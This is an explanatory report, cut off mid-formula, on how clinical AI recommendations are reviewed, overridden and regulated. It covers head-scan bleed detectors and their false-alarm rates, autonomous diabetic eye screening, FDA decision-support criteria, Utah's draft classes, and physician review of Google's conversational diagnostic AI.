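# Human and regulatory control of clinical AI: how recommendations are reviewed, corrected and stopped

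## How an AI recommendation reaches a patient and who can change it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose patients, treat them or sort them by urgency (triage). It flags suspicious scans, suggests diagnoses, drafts treatment plans and, in a few places, renews prescriptions. Some of its outputs are wrong. Oversight means having both the authority and the practical ability to examine an AI output or system and to change, reject or stop it. Doctors, hospitals, developers, regulators, courts and patients each have some of that power, at different times and over different things.

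A decision-support tool's output has no effect until a clinician decides to act on it, while the output of a decision-making, or autonomous, tool takes effect without a clinician first judging that case. Legal categories are finer than this, but the steps from data to treatment are much the same for both kinds of tool. Software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head is a good example, because many companies sell it and several hospitals have published counts of its mistakes.

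### From the scanner to the bedside

When a seventy-year-old man falls and hits his head, the emergency doctor orders a scan, the scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and the archive passes a copy to the AI software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an oversight framework that works through this use of AI, lists movement, poor image quality and earlier surgery among the things that degrade the software's performance, and notes that images sometimes never reach the AI server. A radiographer can repeat a blurred scan. The hospital also chooses the scan settings, which can affect the software's performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a head-scan triage tool from the company Annalise-AI, and the FDA's published summary (2023) shows that, at the same alarm setting, the tool found 91.4% of bleeds between the skull and the brain on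 scans with thin image slices and 82.4% on scans with thicker ones.

The software turns the images into a score. Annalise-AI's tool does this with a neural network trained on more than 200,000 head scans that radiologists had labelled. A clinician could easily misread the raw score, for example by taking 0.09 to mean a 9% chance of a bleed. In the company's test on thin-slice scans for bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain, every scan that scored above 0.083 had a bleed. Only the developer can change how the network computes the score, usually by retraining it.

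Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags, and specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. At a threshold of 0.014, the Annalise-AI tool flagged 98.0% of those same bleeds and left 89.4% of the clean scans unflagged, while at 0.083 the figures were 89.8% and 100%. The better setting depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed bleed. This is a medical judgement, but hospitals often use the vendor's default.

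Hospitals that use one AI threshold for all their mammography machines may flag more mammograms than they need to. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports best thresholds of 16, 30 and 37 for three makes of machine running the same software. Setting the threshold by machine cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, with no fall in the rate of cancers found. But hospitals can't always adjust the threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* tested two products at factory settings because at least one vendor did not provide both scores and adjustable thresholds.

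The Annalise-AI tool marks a scan in the radiologist's worklist so that someone reads it sooner. In the company's own test, marking the scan took about 82 seconds. According to the FDA's summary, the tool never lowers the priority label on a scan, but moving one patient forward in the queue still moves others back, and nobody approves the move. Other products draw coloured overlays on the image. Either design can fail if the output arrives too late. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a US network. Seven of their comments were complaints that output was late or missing when they dictated their reports.

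The radiologist then reads the scan, which is the step most people have in mind when they speak of human control. Under the FDA (2025) clearance of Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a newer bleed detector, the radiologist must still view the full images, and scans without a flag stay in the ordinary queue. The radiologist can accept the flag, ignore it, ask a colleague or override it. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change the system's recommendation. The radiologist then signs a report.

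The emergency doctor acts on that report. If it shows a bleed, the doctor may call a neurosurgeon. If it rules one out in a patient with a suspected stroke, the doctor may consider a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous if the report missed a bleed. A doctor who sees the patient getting drowsier despite a clean report can order another scan, and may be the last person able to prevent harm. The patient's outcome comes too late to prevent that harm, but it can still help improve the system if someone compares it with the software's output from days earlier.

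### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

A radiologist who sees an alarm for a bleed needs to know how likely a bleed is. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, gives that probability. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough to determine it, because it also depends heavily on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned.

Suppose that 1,000 people have emergency head scans and 50 of them have a bleed. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the 50 bleeds. It also flags 10% of the 950 clean scans, which makes 95 false alarms. Of 140 alarms, 45 are true, so the positive predictive value is 32%, and about two alarms in three are false. Give the same software 1,000 scans of which half show a bleed, and it produces 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 90%. Writing *p* for the share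 of scans with a bleed:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A larger share of alarms can be true in the tests reported in a clearance document than in practice, because the test scans may include more bleeds. The company behind Scaida BrainCT-ICH tested it on 294 scans, 63.9% of which showed a bleed, and measured a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7%. At those rates, about 93% of alarms would be true in that collection, compared with about 27% in an emergency department where 4.5% of scans show a bleed.

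The 4.5% comes from *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026), which ran three products on the same scans at a Stockholm hospital. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested one product, RAPID ICH, in Denmark.

| Product and place | Scans | Bleeds | True alarms | False alarms | Missed bleeds | Positive predictive value |
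|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID ICH 1.0, Denmark | 844 | 63 | 55 | 203 | 8 | 21.3% |
| Unnamed product A, Stockholm | 3,902 | 176 | 108 | 105 | 68 | 50.7% |
| Unnamed product B, Stockholm | 3,902 | 176 | 112 | 94 | 64 | 54.4% |
| Aidoc, Stockholm | 3,902 | 176 | 159 | 39 | 17 | 80.3% |

Even when a finding is rare, most of a product's alarms can be true. In the example above, true alarms outnumber false ones once specificity passes about 95%. Aidoc's specificity was 99.0%, and four in five of its alarms were true. Product A's was 97.2%, and about half its alarms were false. The Danish figures are for an old version on scans from 2021, and the maker has since reported much better ones. Rarity affects human readers too, and a first-year trainee who read the same Danish scans had a positive predictive value of 45.5%. The Stockholm sensitivities may be slightly too high for radiologists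 and products alike, since nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three products had called clean.

False alarms also change how people treat true ones. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 radiologists who used another product. Only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and only two said they trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression. It is reasonable to distrust a tool that is usually wrong when it disagrees, but radiologists who do so may dismiss a correct alert about something they missed. In Stockholm, Aidoc flagged six of the eight bleeds that two radiologists in turn missed.

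### Correcting one case and correcting the system

In the Danish study, calcium deposits in a normal brain structure caused 58 of the false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses these alarms protects those patients, but the tool will keep flagging the same kind of deposit in others. Somebody else has to change the threshold, retrain the network or stop using it on the patients it gets wrong. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into real-time oversight, which corrects a single output before it does harm; systemic oversight, which corrects the tool or how people use it; and compliance oversight, which enforces law and contracts.

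Clinicians have most of the control over individual cases. The radiologist can override the AI's output, and the treating doctor can question the radiologist's report. A reviewing specialist can correct both the output and the report, sometimes after the fact. At the Stockholm hospital, a trainee usually reads the emergency scan first, and a qualified radiologist reads it again within a few days. The first readers missed 24 of the 176 bleeds, and the second readers missed eight.

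Patients' control over AI recommendations varies more than anyone else's. A patient with a head injury may be unconscious and probably doesn't know that software analyzed his scan. He or his family can ask for a second opinion, complain or sue. People with type 1 diabetes who wear an automated insulin pump have more control. The pump adjusts their background insulin while they sleep, but they can reject a suggested dose or switch off the automation at any time, and they can notice from shakiness or sweating that the glucose sensor is wrong.

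A hospital can change how the system is used throughout its own site. In the worked example by Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee limits the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the uses where it has gone wrong and reports the fault to the vendor. The developer can retrain the model or redesign the display for every customer at once, but learns of most faults only if hospitals report them. A regulator can demand changes, restrict the approved use or withdraw approval. Courts rule on one patient's injury, usually years later, but a ruling on who must pay can change how other doctors and companies behave.

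Clinicians see an AI system's errors as they treat patients, but the people who can repair the software mostly don't. When a clinician overrides a recommendation, this helps the next patient only if the hospital records the override and someone reads the records. Some problems are also hard for clinicians to see. One is drift, a change in a system's performance over time because patients, equipment, practice or the software have changed. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time may miss drift that is obvious in a monthly count of alarms.

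### Three positions for the human

In prior approval, which engineers call having a human "in the loop", a person approves each output before it affects the patient. For example, a radiologist signs every report that the software has drafted.

A person can also watch while the system acts and step in when something looks wrong, which is usually called being "on the loop". The insulin pump works this way for much of the day, delivering doses itself while the wearer responds to alarms.

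Alternatively, a person can set the rules beforehand and look at totals afterwards. The rules specify which patients the system may handle, at what threshold, and when it must hand a case to a clinician (escalation). Retrospective review checks all outputs, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers many sectors, argues that oversight can matter most while a system is running, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That is a fair point about any single patient, but approving every case takes clinicians' time, people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and neither method is much good at revealing a pattern spread over thousands of scans. The timing of oversight can also vary within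 one product. With the head-scan software, nobody approves the reordering of the queue, a radiologist approves every diagnosis, and a safety team may review the month's errors.

### What oversight needs in order to work

A person in one of these positions may not be able to do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the person needs all four of the following: causal power (a real ability to change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). In a hospital, this means having information, competence, time, authority and a motive to use them.

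Before the report goes out, the reviewer needs to have the images, the output and the software's known weak spots on the screen. The reviewer also needs to be competent to find a bleed unaided and to know that this product confuses calcium with blood. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests periodically testing staff without the software's help.

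Hospitals are more tempted to cut review time than to neglect the other conditions, since they often buy the software to save time. The checklist proposes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments that were sometimes unsafe. The EDPS says that the providers counted on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

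A formal right to overrule an algorithm may not be usable in practice. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed from 2014 to 2019. Advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. The checklist therefore includes both a written right to override and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. A job description can give staff authority more easily than a motive to use it. About a third of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and a target for scans read per hour rewards agreeing with it quickly.

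The EDPS warns that even with all five in place, oversight does not make up for a badly designed system, and that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be in use. How this applies to the Danish bleed detector depends on what its alarms can trigger. As long as a radiologist reads every scan anyway, 203 false alarms in three months take up some time and patience. If the alarms had triggered treatment directly, each false one would have started care for a bleed that was not there.

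## The difference between tools that advise and tools that decide

Software that flags bleeding on head scans advises on a diagnosis, because a radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not. Software that looks for diabetic eye disease can make the diagnosis without a specialist. Many products fall between these two, and US regulators, state legislators and the people who write billing codes each define the boundary between advising and deciding differently.

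### A tool that plainly decides

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and a leading cause of preventable blindness in working-age adults. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at a family practice take two photographs of each eye and send them to the company's server. If the photographs are good enough, the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result come back later for another test.

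The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed, describes a trial at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Of the 900 people who enrolled, 819 had usable results from both the software and a panel of expert readers. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%).

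That leaves 65 false alarms and 25 missed cases. An eye specialist examines the people with false alarms and can correct the mistake. Nobody does this for the people with missed cases, who go home with a negative result. The FDA warns physicians to review the results, but a family doctor with a negative result has no second reading of the photographs to compare it with. The software missed nobody at level 43 or above on the standard severity scale, but it missed one of 29 people with significant swelling near the centre of the retina. The software has the most control over the patients it clears, who may be 85–90% of those screened, according to Hanhart and colleagues.

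In 2018 the FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for photographs from one model of camera. The software does not check for glaucoma or any other disease, though a specialist examining the same eye might notice one.

Digital Diagnostics now sells the system as LumineticsCore. On its *LumineticsCore* product page, the company promises a diagnosis within 30 seconds, with no need for a specialist to read the images afterwards. The FDA cleared a later version in June 2022, according to Innolitics. It has also cleared two competing systems, EyeArt (in 2020) and Aeye-DS, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. US billing codes class this kind of retinal imaging as autonomous. The medical coding organisation AAPC contrasts that category with "augmentative" AI, whose output a physician must interpret,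 and notes that the autonomous category has three levels, depending on how much a physician is involved.

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. At Johns Hopkins, a positive or non-diagnostic result triggers a referral to the eye institute. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 patients there and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes a cohort study in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had retinal imaging for retinopathy, and very little of that imaging used AI.

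### What US law exempts

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's device rules. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
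2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

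The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The FDA lists the guidance as final, but such guidance is not legally binding.

The first criterion depends on the type of data the software analyses, not on who makes the decision. Software that analyses a head scan is a device even if a radiologist reads every image, and so is software that only measures a nodule. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) criticises the FDA for not saying how many readings make a pattern. Many regulated devices therefore only give advice, so device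 status does not show that a product makes decisions.

Small differences can determine whether the FDA regulates a product, as these examples from the guidance show.

| The FDA leaves alone | The FDA regulates | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from smoking history, blood pressure and similar data | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, from the same data | Urgency |
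| A summary of a radiologist's findings, with one suggested diagnosis | The same summary, from software that also analyses the image | Image analysis |
| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| A ranked list of cancer drugs, with the supporting studies | A ranked list of depression treatments, without the full studies | Whether the doctor can check the basis |

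To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected data and show the doctor how the logic applied to that person. The agency now also warns against giving the doctor too much detail. These measures concern whether a doctor could check the software's recommendations. A maker may need to run usability tests, but the criterion doesn't require anyone to count how many doctors do check once the product is in use.

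### Single answers and urgent decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a medical device, while software that gave a list of options could be exempt. The law firm Covington points out that this seemed to require developers to offer a list even when only one option made medical sense. The FDA still reads the law the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. One of its examples is a tool that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

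Under the guidance, such software is still legally a device, and the FDA has only chosen not to act. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, goes further than the guidance when it describes the change as letting the software count as exempt. Covington also notes that the agency does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. Doctors are often trying to answer that same question, and the developer now has to answer it before them, for patients it has never seen.

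In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. In the version of 6 January 2026, it moved this rule to the fourth criterion, reasoning that a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. That version kept some of the old wording by mistake, and the reissue of 29 January removed a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages. Little has changed for products. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is still a device, as is software that uses a radiologist's written findings to recommend transferring a stroke patient to a larger hospital.

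The FDA justifies its rule on time-critical decisions by citing automation bias, which it expects to be worse when there is no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their working lives, and that the FDA's only citation is a 2004 aeronautics paper. That paper is weak support, but doctors' experience with urgent decisions does not show that they check software well when hurried. A more practical problem is that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Its examples depend on how soon the patient needs treatment, so a decision about chronic back pain is not time-critical even if the doctor has only five minutes to make it.

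### Utah's three classes

States license the people who practise medicine, and they have begun to write their own rules for AI. By the end of July 2026, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, according to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. On 24 November, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", which it had prepared with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes:

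- An **assistive** system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
- A **directive** system follows a written protocol that has been approved in advance, and a provider reviews what it did only afterwards.
- An **integrated autonomous** system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review, which the draft defines as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient.

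Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state. LumineticsCore seems to be autonomous under this wording, so a Utah clinic might need such an agreement to use a product that the FDA authorised in 2018.

The FDA's criteria depend mainly on the software's input data and its maker's intended purpose, while Utah's classes depend on what happens between the output and the patient. A tool that ranks treatments from a scan is a device to the FDA but could still be assistive in Utah. A tool that uses only written records might be exempt from FDA rules as designed, then become directive in Utah when a hospital lets it place orders.

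### Three cases near the line

Suppose a doctor near the end of a short appointment types a patient's symptoms into a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to answer questions in ordinary language. The LLM returns one diagnosis and a well-written explanation. The FDA's guidance allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but an LLM can write an equally confident answer when they are not. The guidance mentions AI only as one method a developer might use, and Covington notes that it does not address chatbots for clinicians.

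The explanation may help the doctor, but she can test it only by opening the sources and considering what else could cause the symptoms. If she has no time for that, she is likely to accept the answer because it reads well. Hanhart and colleagues describe a related change in the reading of retinal scans, where the physician goes from interpreting the images to validating the software's interpretation. Under Utah's draft, the doctor's tool could be classed as assistive, because she makes an affirmative decision when she signs the order, or as autonomous if she has too little time for the review to count as meaningful.

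Whether a tool advises or decides depends on the reviewer's expertise as well as her time. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Utah has approved a pilot in which dental hygienists make certain diagnoses with an AI tool that reads X-rays, without involving a dentist. The hygienist formally decides, but if she could not have read the X-ray reliably on her own, she has little basis for rejecting the tool's reading. In that case, the tool comes closer to deciding than it would if a dentist used it.

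A triage tool that only reorders a queue still decides how long each patient waits, even though a specialist will read every scan. If a radiologist reads ten scans an hour and a patient has 30 scans ahead of his, he waits three hours. If the software then moves ten flagged scans in front of his, he waits four. If he has a bleed that the software missed, he waits the extra hour without anyone having decided that it is safe. How much this matters depends on the length of the queue and the urgency of the disease.

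Some triage tools also decide who leaves the queue, and for most of the people they remove, that decision is final. In a model that Retinal Physician describes, human graders check every image set that the AI flags. Researchers have evaluated this model for England's diabetic eye screening programme. In one evaluation, graders also checked a random 10% of the image sets that the AI cleared, so a case it wrongly cleared had a nine in ten chance of never reaching a human grader. With about 2.2 million people screened each year, the best of eight products in a later comparison would take about 1.7 million screening episodes away from human graders, and the worst about 572,000. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011, but most national programmes have not.

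A tool that advises can become one that decides, with no change to the underlying model, if its orders go through by default. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software flags low potassium in a patient whose doctor has prescribed digoxin, a heart drug. A hospital could build on this in stages. At first the software would show only the warning. Later it would also fill in an order for potassium, which the doctor would have to sign. Finally, it would send the order to the pharmacy after an hour unless the doctor canceled it. Extra potassium can be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, and a doctor busy with someone else may not see the order in time.

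The recommendation is the same at every stage, but when the order is sent automatically, the patient gets the drug if the doctor does nothing. Under Utah's draft, this kind of arrangement does not count as meaningful review. The version that needs a signature is harder to classify. It is formally advice, but a hurried doctor has a reason to accept the order if accepting it takes one click and changing it takes ten.

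### Whether the label or the practice should count

The LLM and the default order show how a tool sold as advice can decide in practice. Management can also turn advice into decisions, as it did in some of the Polish job centres. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether this is happening, because clinicians should nearly always accept the output of a tool that is nearly always right. The tool's error rate is also needed. If 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and clinicians reject only ten, they have accepted at least 20 wrong ones, even if they believe they are checking carefully.

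Classifying tools by intended use has practical advantages. A regulator has to decide before a product goes on sale, when it can't yet observe how clinicians use it. The maker controls the design, instructions and advertising claims, but not how many patients a hospital gives each doctor. The maker also needs to know which rules apply before it spends money on trials. An unnumbered House bill in the Iowa Legislature takes this approach, defining "advisory AI" as AI whose output is "intended to inform but not substitute for independent clinical judgment", where the provider or user is expected to review each suggestion.

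This approach is weak because the maker writes the statement of intended use and gains from calling its product advisory. Several of the FDA's examples of software it leaves unregulated include the condition that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output. A maker can easily add that sentence to its instructions, and a hospital can then buy the product because it expects to spend less time on review. The rules can also distort product design. National Law Review reports concerns, including from former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, that the 2022 guidance would lead developers to limit what their products could do to avoid regulation.

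The argument for classifying tools by actual use is that patients are exposed to what happens in the clinic, even if the label describes something else. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in *Policy Work* that it wants a liability rule that "puts responsibility where the real decision was made". A tool can also be less autonomous in use than its reputation suggests. Utah is known for letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, but Tanner reported in November 2026 that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

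How a tool is actually used is harder to establish. The same software might advise doctors on a well-staffed day shift and make most of the decisions at night. Staffing cuts that a maker knew nothing about could leave it responsible for a class of product it never meant to sell. Someone also has to collect evidence of how the software is used, and the hospital that holds the records may not want to discover that its doctors are approving outputs without reading them.

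Regulators can use different tests for different purposes. Intended use is the more workable test for deciding what may go on sale, provided the regulator also asks whether a clinician could realistically do the review the label describes. Actual use is the better test once a hospital has installed the tool. Utah's draft would require hospitals to record in writing the class of every AI tool they run, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. Under such a rule, a hospital that switched on automatic potassium orders would have to move the tool out of the assistive class, even if the maker had not changed its code or label.

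## Requiring a specialist to approve each decision

If a specialist must approve each decision before it takes effect, treatment is delayed when the specialist is busy instead of going ahead unchecked. Prior approval is harder to arrange for a chatbot that interviews patients than for software that drafts a radiologist's reports. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot will probably ask what is wrong, and the chatbot may answer before any doctor has seen the conversation.

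### What the reviewer sees and can do

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental LLM-based system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version called guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE) that takes the patient's history but leaves all individual advice to a primary care physician. It is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or suggest a test, drug, referral or change of habits tailored to that patient.

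g-AMIE starts with general questions. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. A separate AI component checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

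The physician reviews the case later on a screen called the "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The screen shows the transcript on the left, a draft note in the middle, and a draft message to the patient on the right. The note contains the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives a diagnosis only after the physician approves it.

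In interviews, physicians who used the cockpit asked for ways to call the patient back, schedule a blood test or scan, or send an ambulance, in addition to those two choices. Without these options, a reviewer who is unsure about a single symptom must either guess or book a new appointment.

The researchers kept the draft and the edited version of every note, and asked reviewers how clinically important their edits were. A hospital that keeps only the signed version can count approvals but can't tell whether its reviewers make the drafts better or worse.

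### How g-AMIE and its reviewers performed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. UK guidance expects physician associates to handle only half of the conditions independently. An actor played each case three times, once each to g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes in the cockpit without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written them, and 19 other physicians graded the results.

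| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

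g-AMIE did better than the clinicians on most measures, but the reviewers added little to its diagnoses. Their edits improved the list of diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. The graders also thought that reviewers had made the right decision about the message in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% of cases, they judged that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

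The reviewers may have been more useful than these grades suggest. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added tests or more urgent care, which the grading scales may not have captured well. Their edits also tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations. Some of the decline in diagnostic quality could be regression to the mean, since high-scoring drafts have more room to fall than to rise.

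Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. The two times come from separate experiments, and doctors don't usually consult by typing. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review. Reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time.

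The study gives stronger evidence that this form of approval is feasible than that g-AMIE interviews patients better than clinicians do. According to *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), it probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in taking a history without giving advice. Only one grader per case judged whether an interview contained advice, and in earlier work three medical students agreed on this for only 80% of replies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all of its authors.

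### Watching the conversation live

A doctor can instead watch the whole conversation and step in when something goes wrong. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried this with 100 real patients of a primary care clinic in Boston. In the days before an urgent care appointment, each patient chatted with a version of AMIE that does name possible diagnoses. A physician watched on a shared screen, with camera and microphone off, and had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

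- someone seemed at immediate risk of harm, from the patient or otherwise;
- the AI was causing the patient significant distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation;
- the patient asked to stop.

The seven physicians who shared this work never stopped a chat. They made remarks to three patients, one to check for a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the physician talked with the patient to clear up any errors.

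If 3% of all such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care, which removed many of the patients for whom a mistake could be most dangerous. Halfway through, they switched to a faster underlying model because the first was too slow, so neither model had more than about 50 supervised chats. Patients also knew a doctor was watching and may have behaved differently as a result.

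Live supervision protects patients from a wrong diagnosis less well than approval does, because the patient reads the diagnosis when the doctor does. The doctor can correct it, but the patient may already be frightened or falsely reassured. However, a doctor who is present can respond to distress at once, while a g-AMIE reviewer might read about it hours later.

Live supervision also takes a doctor's time for the whole chat, and the patient still sees another doctor afterwards. Some older patients needed long chats because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of enrolled patients couldn't finish because of device problems. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take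 over.

The doctor at the appointment was supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they had had no chance to read this material. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email each transcript. If approval by these doctors had been the only safeguard, about a quarter of the surveyed cases would have gone unreviewed or had to wait.

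### What Utah would count as review

Under Utah's draft law, the provider who evaluates an output before it reaches the patient must also have the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five arrangements that would not count as meaningful review:

1. The clinician checks only a sample of the outputs.
2. The clinician checks after the output has reached the patient.
3. The clinician confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
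4. The output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.
5. The clinician is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly.

The g-AMIE cockpit would probably meet the draft's requirement, provided the physician had enough time for each case. Live supervision of AMIE probably would not, because patients read its suggestions as they appeared unless the supervisor stopped the chat. Live supervision still has some value, and a hospital could continue to supervise chats or audit samples, but neither would allow it to classify a tool as assistive.

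The rule against overloaded reviewers is likely to be the hardest to enforce. An inspector could check the software's settings for a default order and the hospital's written procedures for sampling, but whether a doctor had enough time depends on how many cases arrived that day and how difficult they were. Records of how long each case stayed open would help, although a quick approval may only mean that the case was easy.

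A review can meet all the conditions in Utah's draft and still leave patients worse off, because the draft covers how clinicians review outputs, not how often they are right.

### When approval lowers the number of errors

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also introduce new ones. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false-correction rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones.

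The errors that get past the reviewer make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases. The reviewer also spoils some of the outputs that were right, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. So:

errors after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that the reviewer must fix more outputs than he or she spoils. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

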